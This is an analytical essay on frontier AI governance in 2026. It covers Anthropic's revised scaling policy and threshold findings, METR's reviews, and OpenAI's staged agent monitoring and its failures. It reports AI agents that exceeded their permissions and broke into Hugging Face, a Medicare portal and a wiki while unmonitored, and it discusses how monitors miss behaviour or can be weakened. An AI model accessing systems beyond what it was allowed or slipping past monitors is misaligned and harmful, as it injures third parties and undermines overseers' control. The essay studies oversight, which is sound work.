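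Anthropic's record fits this pattern. It adopted its ASL-3 filters when it only suspected they were needed, and the burden was manageable. The next level would have required protecting its models from state-backed hackers, which Karnofsky thought impossible in the time available without something like a pause, potentially lasting years. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. Karnofsky doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but wanted to remove it.

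This account is credible because it comes from someone who worked on the decisions and had little to gain by admitting the pressure. But it doesn't show that dropping the pause was the best remedy. Anthropic could have given the decision to people who don't bear the burden of a pause, or added intermediate steps so that the burden grew gradually. Its current policy even mentions that earlier thresholds with lighter requirements might be sensible. Removing the pause makes it easier to admit that a model is dangerous, but it also means that less happens after the admission.

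### Was it a promise?

Many of the angriest critics accepted that circumstances had changed, but they objected because Anthropic's staff had described the policy as binding. Critics recalled employees saying that it tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses, and some said that people had relied on it when choosing jobs. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

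Karnofsky accepts part of the criticism, writing that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself and that Anthropic was responsible for this. But the company had always reserved the right to revise its policy, and the waiver clause had been there from the start. Karnofsky would have argued for a much less ambitious policy in 2023 if people were going to treat it as unchangeable, and wants them to judge each revision on its merits.

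Anyone who read the footnotes knew that Anthropic could change its policy, but most people judge a promise by what the company's staff tell them. A promise can't solve the problem of time inconsistency if the company can withdraw it when the time comes to keep it. If Anthropic meant the policy as a first draft, it should have discouraged people from relying on it.

Critics also feared that other companies would follow. GovAI noted that many had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and might now weaken their own commitments without adding the new reports. Karnofsky doubts that this would lose much, because he thinks no frontier company would significantly slow down on the basis of such a policy anyway. But even an unreliable commitment can have some effect, since a company may want to avoid the criticism it would attract by openly breaking it.

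Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked best as a way to get things done inside the company. Making models resistant to jailbreaks required work from many departments with other priorities, and the policy made it clear that leadership supported this goal. It worked because the goal was hard but achievable. Staff preparing for the next level had no such goal, so they could either try long shots that would probably waste resources or make small improvements and hope the requirements didn't apply soon. Karnofsky expects that embarrassment and poor performance reviews will still push staff to meet published goals, but admits that this pressure is weaker than the threat of having to stop training.

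GovAI's researchers began with a rather negative view and became more positive as they studied the details. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep its commitment to pause and follow through, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment but use the waiver clause, which would tempt it to play down its own contribution to the risk. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why, which they preferred.

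Even so, GovAI argued that dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, although it had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. It also objected that Anthropic would set its own goals and judge its own progress. It thought Anthropic could have made firm promises with little downside, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level of capability. And if competition was the main problem, GovAI argued, Anthropic should have been lobbying harder for regulation.

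The third option looks best partly because GovAI compared it with only two others. Anthropic could also have kept the pause but limited it to a short, fixed period, long enough to alert governments and see whether rivals would join in. That would have limited its losses to competitors and still sent a signal that a published report can't easily match. Karnofsky objects that, while the evidence is ambiguous, people would mostly see such a pause as crying wolf.

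### Later versions and the roadmap

Anthropic published four versions of its policy in the 29 months before the rewrite, and four amendments to the new one in the following five months. Most were modest, and some strengthened oversight.

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 3.1, April 2026 | Defined a doubling of progress by what AI can do, not by researchers' productivity; confirmed that Anthropic may still pause if it chooses |
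| 3.2, April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel weapons and the rules on reporting between risk reports |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Clarified the automated research threshold again |

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company has to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning or chance to object. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the changes since the previous one, including those to both thresholds, which makes amendments easy to trace afterwards.

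Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for security, model behaviour, protection against misuse, and public policy. These goals are not commitments, but the company says it will grade its progress publicly and try not to lower a goal just because it can't meet it.

Anthropic's early record of meeting its goals is good. In April 2026, it reported that it had launched its "moonshot" security projects, which explore unconventional ways to protect its systems, and had finished an internal report on how the length of time it keeps user data affects its safeguards. It replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for the projects themselves. This was sensible because a company can launch a project without making anything safer.

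The third completed goal was harder. Anthropic wanted a way of finding jailbreaks at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 2027. It met the goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September.

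These results support Karnofsky's claim that specific, achievable goals can motivate a company without the threat of a pause. The evidence is limited, though, because Anthropic chose the goals, ran the comparison and decided that it had succeeded. A better test will come when a goal conflicts with a product launch.

### What Anthropic declared in November 2026

In autumn 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to disclose its risks to investors. In *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for automated research. In a second amendment on 10 November, it reported that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based the determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current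 ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the filings and found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, described this as activating part of the safety framework. The finding did trigger part of the policy, but it didn't require a pause.

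There are two ways to meet the threshold. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Alternatively, the company could "observe or expect" AI progress at double its earlier pace, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase and further acceleration likely. The November finding was based on the second. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers and had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the November finding was about a trend rather than a single model.

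Whether progress has doubled depends heavily on the baseline. Because gains multiply, the speed-up is

speed-up = log(actual yearly gain) ÷ log(baseline yearly gain)

If AI improved 100-fold in a year, the speed-up would be 2.1 with a ninefold baseline, above the threshold of 2, but only 1.85 with a 12-fold baseline. Anthropic compares its progress with both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended pace it has seen without such help. If it decides that AI contributed little to an earlier burst of progress, that burst can become part of the baseline and make the threshold harder to reach.

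In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two and was fairly confident that the speed-up in 2025 came from causes other than AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR had seen the private version of the report and, according to Zinner, calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a speed-up of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold. Estimates of this kind are not accurate enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the researchers had to rely on judgment.

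Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to take five steps:

- complete its moonshot security projects
- record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff or by AI systems
- assess its models' behaviour systematically, partly by examining their inner workings
- get better at finding jailbreaks than the participants in its bug bounty
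- publish its progress and findings in risk reports, with review by at least one independent outside party

Anthropic had already launched the moonshots and reported meeting the jailbreak goal. The finding therefore added less new work than its importance might suggest.

Stricter duties apply to "highly capable" models, those that Anthropic concludes have crossed the threshold. If a risk report covers such a model and omits information readers need to judge the risk, Anthropic must commission a full outside review. If Anthropic is also clearly ahead of its rivals, it must delay until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained. It is unclear whether either duty applied in November, because the finding was about models Anthropic expected to build. The duty to delay does cover a model the company "will imminently develop", but only if there is clear evidence that the company is ahead. Anthropic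 told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

The episode somewhat supports the argument about incentives. With no automatic pause at stake, Anthropic declared a threshold met on the basis of a forecast, before it thought any current model had crossed it. But investors can sue over a prospectus that leaves out important facts, and this may have encouraged candour as much as the new policy did. Outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic doesn't identify the models in the filing or say how much acceleration it expects, and it kept some of its forecasts out of METR's published assessment.

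On 30 November, Anthropic announced a delay after all. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to strengthen safeguards against unauthorized hacking and might extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory in January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the delay more broadly, as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

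The delay applied to release, not to development. Anthropic's chief executive announced it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and describes the company's recent steps as voluntary. Anthropic saw a danger that its policy didn't list and chose a response, and it remained free to decide in January whether six weeks had been enough.

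## How ongoing monitoring works and where it fails

A developer that decides what to do as events unfold, as Anthropic did with its six-week delay, can respond only to dangers it notices. For monitoring to work, software or staff must watch the model and flag anything odd, a person must review the flag, someone with authority must stop the activity, and someone must tell the people outside the company who may be affected. If each of these five steps worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would work together about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

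### OpenAI's system

By March 2026, OpenAI had spent five months using its GPT-5.4 Thinking model to monitor its internal coding agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a web browser. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reported that the system had checked tens of millions of trajectories, the full records of what an agent did on a task. About 1,000 set off moderate-severity alerts, which a person then had to review, and many of those came from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. No trajectory set off an alert at the highest level.

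That is about seven alerts a day, few enough for a small team to read. But OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on its frontier training runs, and left out some other work in which models could use tools.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a broader system, which the company built after one of its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power at each successive stage. The investigators examine the agent's actions, its written reasoning where available, and the whole run, looking for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

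An example with invented numbers shows why a developer would monitor in stages. Suppose agents carry out 10 million runs, of which 100 are dangerous. A first check that takes little compute catches 95% of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones, producing 95 real alarms and about 100,000 false ones. A second check that takes more compute, applied only to the flagged runs, keeps 95% of the real alarms and clears 99.9% of the false ones. Staff then have about 190 alerts to read, almost half of them real. But the two checks together miss about ten dangerous runs, while the first alone would miss five.

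OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting the activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This default is in effect an advance commitment built into the monitoring system. It probably matters more than the speed, because staff don't have to prove that something is wrong before they stop an expensive training run.

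The two half-hours add up to an hour, which starts only when the system detects something. That is fast for a training run that lasts weeks. But the OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian Medicare portal in June did so sometime between about four and five in the morning, so a response that took an hour might have come too late. Alerts mostly limit how long an incident lasts. To prevent one that quick, a developer needs controls that block an action before it happens, such as a sandbox, which seals the agent off from other systems.

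The August rules cover all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. For Astra, OpenAI also monitors all other inference with tools (inference means running a trained model to get answers or actions from it). It puts the cost at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. The overhead for the company as a whole is therefore

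overall overhead = 0.2 × share of inference compute monitored

or 2% if OpenAI monitors a tenth of its inference, and 10% if it monitors half. Outsiders can't work out which is closer, because OpenAI didn't disclose the share, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* pointed out. A spokesperson said that customers would not bear the cost. Even so, every extension of coverage adds to the company's costs, which gives it a reason to leave out whatever looks harmless.

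OpenAI reports in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that it has nevertheless extended monitoring to outside customers' use of the model with tools, at a "significant compute cost". In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did.

Astra's lower flag count may not mean that it behaves better than Sol, because OpenAI also reports that Astra's "monitorability" is lower, meaning that it is harder to tell from Astra's reasoning and actions what the model is doing. The number of flags is the number of harmful acts multiplied by the share that the monitor catches. If both models misbehaved 100 times, and the monitor caught 80 of Sol's acts but only 40 of Astra's, Astra would get half the flags without behaving any better. Monitorability may have fallen much less than that, but nobody can infer much from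 a change in flags without knowing how the detection rate changed.

### What goes into a risk report

Alerts deal with one event at a time. In a periodic risk report, a developer considers the overall risk and argues that its models, with all their safeguards, are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic's 186-page August 2026 report covers February to 15 July. It deals with misalignment (models acting on goals their developer didn't intend), automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. On misalignment, Anthropic makes eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that it has thought of the important ways things could go wrong. It then lists reasons it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes. An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors its staff's use of its models. The report also covers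 unreleased models, which makes it one of the few ways for outsiders to learn about internal deployment.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". A security blogger's guide to the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company also raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons. It kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its models now scored too high on its best tests for the results to be informative.

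Anthropic published the report on 14 August, 30 days after the period it covers. It has to publish one every three to six months, so an event on 16 July, the day after that period ended, might not appear in a risk report until February 2027. That delay is acceptable for questions whose answers change slowly, such as whether a type of safeguard is still adequate, but much too long for a warning about an incident.

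The company also keeps a private version, which includes, among other things, some weaknesses in its monitoring that it withholds from the public. It has a fair reason, since publishing them would help anyone planning misuse. But readers of the public version see a stronger monitoring system than the one that exists, and have to rely on someone who has read the private version.

### Why METR agreed with Anthropic and doubted its methods

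The outside reviewer has usually been METR. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report that dealt with automated research. It agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but thought the report's evidence didn't establish this. Part of that evidence was a small staff survey about using the model, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because there was no public sign that Opus 4.6 had automated research in an important field.

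In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three METR researchers, examined the August report's misalignment section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or the way it had trained them. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

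They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, which is the more serious criticism. Suppose a reader initially puts the chance of high risk at 20%. If Anthropic's methods give a rating of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high, a "low" rating should lower that estimate only to about 16%. If the methods missed a high risk just 10% of the time, the same rating would lower it to below 3%.

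The argument from limited ability, which METR accepted in October, also gets weaker with every release because each new model is more capable than the last. Developers will have to rely on safeguards instead.

The October review was fairly lightweight. The three researchers worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote. It redacted nothing, and the review process changed none of their conclusions.

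Reviewers can also be reassured by a lack of known incidents, but how much this should reassure them depends on how thoroughly anyone has looked. When METR (2026) assessed the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 in March, it was confident partly because there had been no major incident in the model's first weeks of use. In August, Anthropic discovered that an early version of the model had gained unauthorised access to somebody else's computer system during a test in January. METR was not wrong about the model's public use, but the January incident had gone unnoticed for months.

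### Gaps in coverage

Anthropic missed the January incident in its first search. In July it scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models might have been able to reach the internet. The tests were meant to be sealed simulations, but an outside partner had built them, and a configuration mistake had left some connected. The scan found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed a further set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material to share with METR. That set contained the fourth case, the January incident.

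The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is fairly strong evidence that the total is close to four, though it relies on one of Anthropic's models to judge the conduct of others. METR's role is also a good argument for outside review, since it helped expose the gap before it had read any of the missing transcripts.

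A gap in Anthropic's ASL-3 filters for biological weapons lasted much longer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on conversations with contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. That is about 400,000 unfiltered conversations a day. Anyone who read in 2025 that Anthropic had activated its safeguards would reasonably have assumed that they applied to everyone.

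The August risk report disclosed other lapses. In one that Mowshowitz lists in *Anthropic Risk Report*, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources while nobody was monitoring them.

Human reviewers can't fill the gaps in automated monitoring by reading more trajectories. According to the security blogger's guide, Anthropic's staff were reviewing about 50 a week by hand. If they chose them at random and one in 10,000 was harmful, they would come across a harmful one about every four years on average. They would do much better by reading the trajectories that the software flags, but they would still miss the harmful ones it doesn't flag.

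No alert goes out when a filter isn't running. Developers could catch this by regularly planting known bad examples in every stream of traffic, including those from contractors and test partners, and checking that an alert arrives. These checks would take little effort and might have cut the eleven months to days.

### Ninety-two days in the Medicare case

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into the Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. It retrieved public and non-public files. The agent lacked the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public models. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords.

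Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
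| From the email's arrival to staff reading it | 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours |
| From staff reading it to the prime minister's office hearing of it | 11 to 19 September | About 8 days |

OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 92 days. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August but may have found it earlier, which would make the detection lag shorter and the reporting delay longer. A 54-day detection lag is slightly longer than the roughly seven weeks after which monitoring alone was no longer the cheapest option in the earlier worked example.

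OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and a search of that size takes time. That makes the first delay easier to excuse than the next 29 days, when the company already knew whose system its agent had entered. Throughout those 29 days, Services Australia was running a portal with a flaw that it didn't know about and that somebody else could have found.

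*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response. Officials were furious about the months of silence, according to *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026). Some AI laws now set deadlines for incident reports, and the Medicare breach has helped the Australian government's case for passing its own AI safety law in 2027.

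### OpenAI's list of incidents

The Medicare breach was one of many incidents. In mid-September, OpenAI published six incidents involving its agents, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It was also introducing a process for staff to report safety problems internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. The company rated two of the latest four "critical", but it had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

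Long delays in detection seem to have been common that summer. Unnamed sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* said OpenAI took about a week to notice even the Hugging Face break-in.

In another case, a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site earlier in the year. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters broke the story, and that unnamed employees admitted they had known for weeks. Better classifiers wouldn't have helped, since the failure to inform the public came after detection.

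A company that searches billions of runs and publishes a list of 19 incidents looks worse than a rival that doesn't search and publishes none. Until others search as hard, the number of incidents a company reports reflects its monitoring at least as much as its models. If journalists and customers treat every disclosure as a scandal, companies will have less reason to search for incidents.

### Alerts with no agreed response

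The Australian government was responsible for the last nine days of the Medicare delay. OpenAI's email, headed "security vulnerability", arrived at 2.42am on a Thursday at an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff found it on Friday afternoon during a daily check of the inbox. They began validating it on Monday and confirmed on Tuesday that the flaw was real. The prime minister's office, the country's AI Safety Institute and its National Cyber Security Coordinator heard about it only on the ninth day.

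None of these steps was unreasonable for an ordinary tip, since an agency that gets many reports has to check them before it alarms ministers. But an AI developer was reporting that its own agent had broken into a government system, and the agency had no procedure for sending such a message straight to senior officials. OpenAI added to the delay by using the public inbox. Agreeing beforehand on a named contact on each side would have saved most of a week.

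Developers can have the same problem internally. OpenAI's August post sets a fixed response only for the highest-priority alerts, where the default is to pause. For lesser alerts, somebody has to decide whether to interrupt the work, and they may be as reluctant as an executive who has to declare a threshold met. If every lesser alert stopped the work, staff would soon start ignoring them. But a company can decide in advance who must review each one, by when, and what happens if nobody does.

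### Harm that monitoring can't undo

Anthropic's August report deals separately with reversible and irreversible threats from internal use of its models, and argues in each case that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. The two kinds of threat call for different safeguards. A reviewer can usually remove a flaw that an agent inserted into the company's code a week earlier, but finding out after a week that an agent sent secret files to an outsider is of little use.

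The unfiltered contractor conversations fall somewhere in between. Anthropic protected later conversations when it closed the gap in April 2026, and it could search the earlier ones for signs of misuse and perhaps alert the police. But if one of the 133 million conversations had contained real help with a biological weapon, the user would still have had that help.

Publishing a model's weights makes nearly every step of monitoring impossible, because users can run the model without the classifiers and the developer has no account to close. Weights can also leak. In early 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights for anyone to download.

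A developer of an open model can still learn from what users and researchers publish about it, and use those findings when deciding whether to release the next one. Monitoring the model itself is most useful during a limited release, before the developer publishes the weights.

### How a company can game monitoring

Companies can define terms such as "incidents" and "severity" in many ways. Suppose a company's agents exceeded their permissions 200 times in a year. In 40 of those cases they reached someone else's system, and in five they did provable damage. The company can truthfully report 200, 40 or five incidents, depending on its definition. A regulator that wants comparable figures has to write the definition itself.

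Companies also have some freedom in how they explain an incident. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic blamed its models' unauthorised access on the faulty test setup, not on misaligned goals, but it later backed away from that explanation. The critic Nathan Calvin included the letter in a list of complaints about the company, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted in reply that the company could have handled the matter better (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). The explanation matters because engineers can fix a faulty setup once, while a model's willingness to use access it shouldn't have could show up anywhere. The two explanations can both be true, since someone left the connection open and the model used it.

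An even simpler way to weaken monitoring is to limit its scope. Calvin also complained that Anthropic has created a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy, with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. But the Medicare agent was internal, and all four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests, so rules that apply only to released models would have missed them all.

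Goodhart's law applies to monitoring too. Training a model against the signal a monitor relies on can make that signal less informative, because the model may stop producing the signal without stopping the behaviour.

Redaction is harder to judge, because companies do have secrets worth keeping. In November, METR published a second, much more thorough study of Anthropic, with extensive access to internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but readers can't check how it reached them, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

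METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. Redactions can be lighter than this. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

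Anthropic assesses itself throughout this process. It writes its own risk reports and chooses its own ratings, and the August report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. The miscounted survey answer shows why somebody else should check. The error was small and probably innocent, but it favoured the company's conclusion, and its staff had let it through.

In September 2026, Amodei promised to go further and give outside evaluators such as METR continuing access to Anthropic, much like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and is too close to the people it assesses. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a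 shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside from an audit. Anthropic can also withdraw any authority it gives the evaluators.

The criticism of METR's independence is only partly convincing, because METR has repeatedly published findings that Anthropic can't have welcomed. The criticism that METR lacks authority is stronger. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor over an unfavourable report, and a supervisor who finds a serious problem can order the bank to fix it. METR has no power to make Anthropic monitor anything, though it can tell the public that the company's monitoring is weak.

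## How both were tested at OpenAI in summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI faced a monitoring failure and an alarming test result within weeks of each other. While OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, the models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* attributes the breach mainly to a research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that the company never meant to release. The alarming test result came from Astra, which OpenAI was preparing for release and which had no part in the breach.

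| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | OpenAI staff notice that models in testing are reaching the open internet |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but the testing continues |
| 5 July | OpenAI starts a security response after an internal service fails |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the breach |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it can't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra |
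| 18 August | OpenAI describes its pauses and promises to revise its Preparedness Framework |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report on the breach |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest training run |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models again |

### What each event caused

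OpenAI gave varying explanations for slowing down. On 18 August, it cited both the breach and the evidence about Astra. The same day, it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", as Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that it had paused certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the incident to harden its systems. This is the most specific of the three accounts, so the two-week pause was probably a response to the breach. Neither post gives the dates of the pause, so outsiders can't check whether it began before the finding about Astra.

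| Measure | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Stopping research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | The breach |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The breach |
| Pausing Astra work that fell short of stricter security rules | The threshold |
| Monitoring all use of Astra with tools | The threshold |
| Limiting access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities | The threshold |
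| Holding back the largest training run until 28 August | Both |
| Revising the Preparedness Framework | Both |

The two-week pause, the measure that got the most attention, was therefore mostly an improvised response to an accident. The threshold led to narrower restrictions on a single model. It is hard to know how strict those restrictions would have been without the breach, because OpenAI was already rebuilding the systems it used to train and test Astra.

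### Why OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model

Before the breach, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told *Fortune* that closely watching agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring".

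OpenAI's advance commitments depended on similar forecasts. Its 2025 framework covers a model before outside release mainly if the company's forecasts suggest it could pose a severe risk during development, or if it is a significant agent already in use inside the company. The research model was not planned for release to customers, and it was not in use in the ordinary sense. If OpenAI underestimated such a model, the model could fall outside both the company's threshold procedure and its monitoring.

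A shared forecast weakens the protection that two safeguards would otherwise give. Suppose a threshold test and a monitoring system each miss 20% of dangerous models, independently of each other. Only 4% would get past both. But if the company uses one forecast to decide where to apply them, and the forecast wrongly clears 10% of dangerous models, the share that gets past both is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.136

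or 13.6%, more than three times as high. Improving the test or the monitor can't bring the figure below 10%, because neither is applied to the models that the forecast clears.

OpenAI had foreseen this kind of accident in its 2025 framework, warning that a model able to get around sandboxing or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track all its other risks. After retrospective testing, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach. But the models were running with reduced safeguards, as tests of dangerous abilities usually require. Leaving a model unmonitored can therefore be especially risky during such a test.

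People at OpenAI saw warning signs, so the lack of monitoring on the model doesn't fully explain the failure. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team noticed models reaching the internet in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the security tool's alert on 27 June. Nobody stopped the testing in response to either sign. The security response that began on 5 July may not have been enough either, since Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) places many of the key events between 7 and 13 July.

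At OpenAI's request, the research groups METR and Redwood Research analysed the incident and published a 91-page report. OpenAI asked them to look only at those seven days in July. That was enough to study how the agents behaved, but it left out the weeks in which staff had missed their chances to intervene. Outsiders have to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of those weeks.

OpenAI's August monitoring rules cover any model at least as capable as Sol, which closes the gap that left the research model unmonitored. But someone still has to estimate whether a new model is that capable, and a large enough underestimate could leave another model unmonitored.

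### Did OpenAI promise a full halt?

The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing only the Astra activities that didn't yet meet its stricter security requirements. By 18 August, some training and testing of Astra was going ahead under the new rules, while a significant number of other jobs remained on hold.

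OpenAI can defend this by arguing that, under the framework's wording, the duty to halt never took effect. In early August it had concluded only that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating. The framework requires extra safeguards during development, not a halt, for a model that OpenAI expects to reach that level. By the time OpenAI rated Astra Critical, it had described the safeguards it thought necessary.

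The defence is reasonable, but it exposes a weakness in the rule. A developer that was unsure whether a model met the threshold could keep working under partial restrictions, then declare the threshold met once its safeguards were ready. The halt would apply only to a developer that reached a firm conclusion before then. OpenAI's first framework dealt with this better because its rule on development also covered models the company forecast would become Critical.

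| | 2023 framework | 2025 framework | What OpenAI did in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model reaches Critical, or OpenAI forecasts that it will | A model reaches Critical; a forecast requires extra safeguards | Acted when it couldn't rule out Critical |
| What stops | Work that adds capability, unless OpenAI can reasonably assure itself that it is safe | "Further development", with no stated exception for safety work | Some Astra work and the largest training run |
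| What ends the stop | Safeguards that bring the remaining risk down to High | A specified Critical standard, with sufficient safeguards during development | New security requirements and OpenAI's judgment that they were enough |

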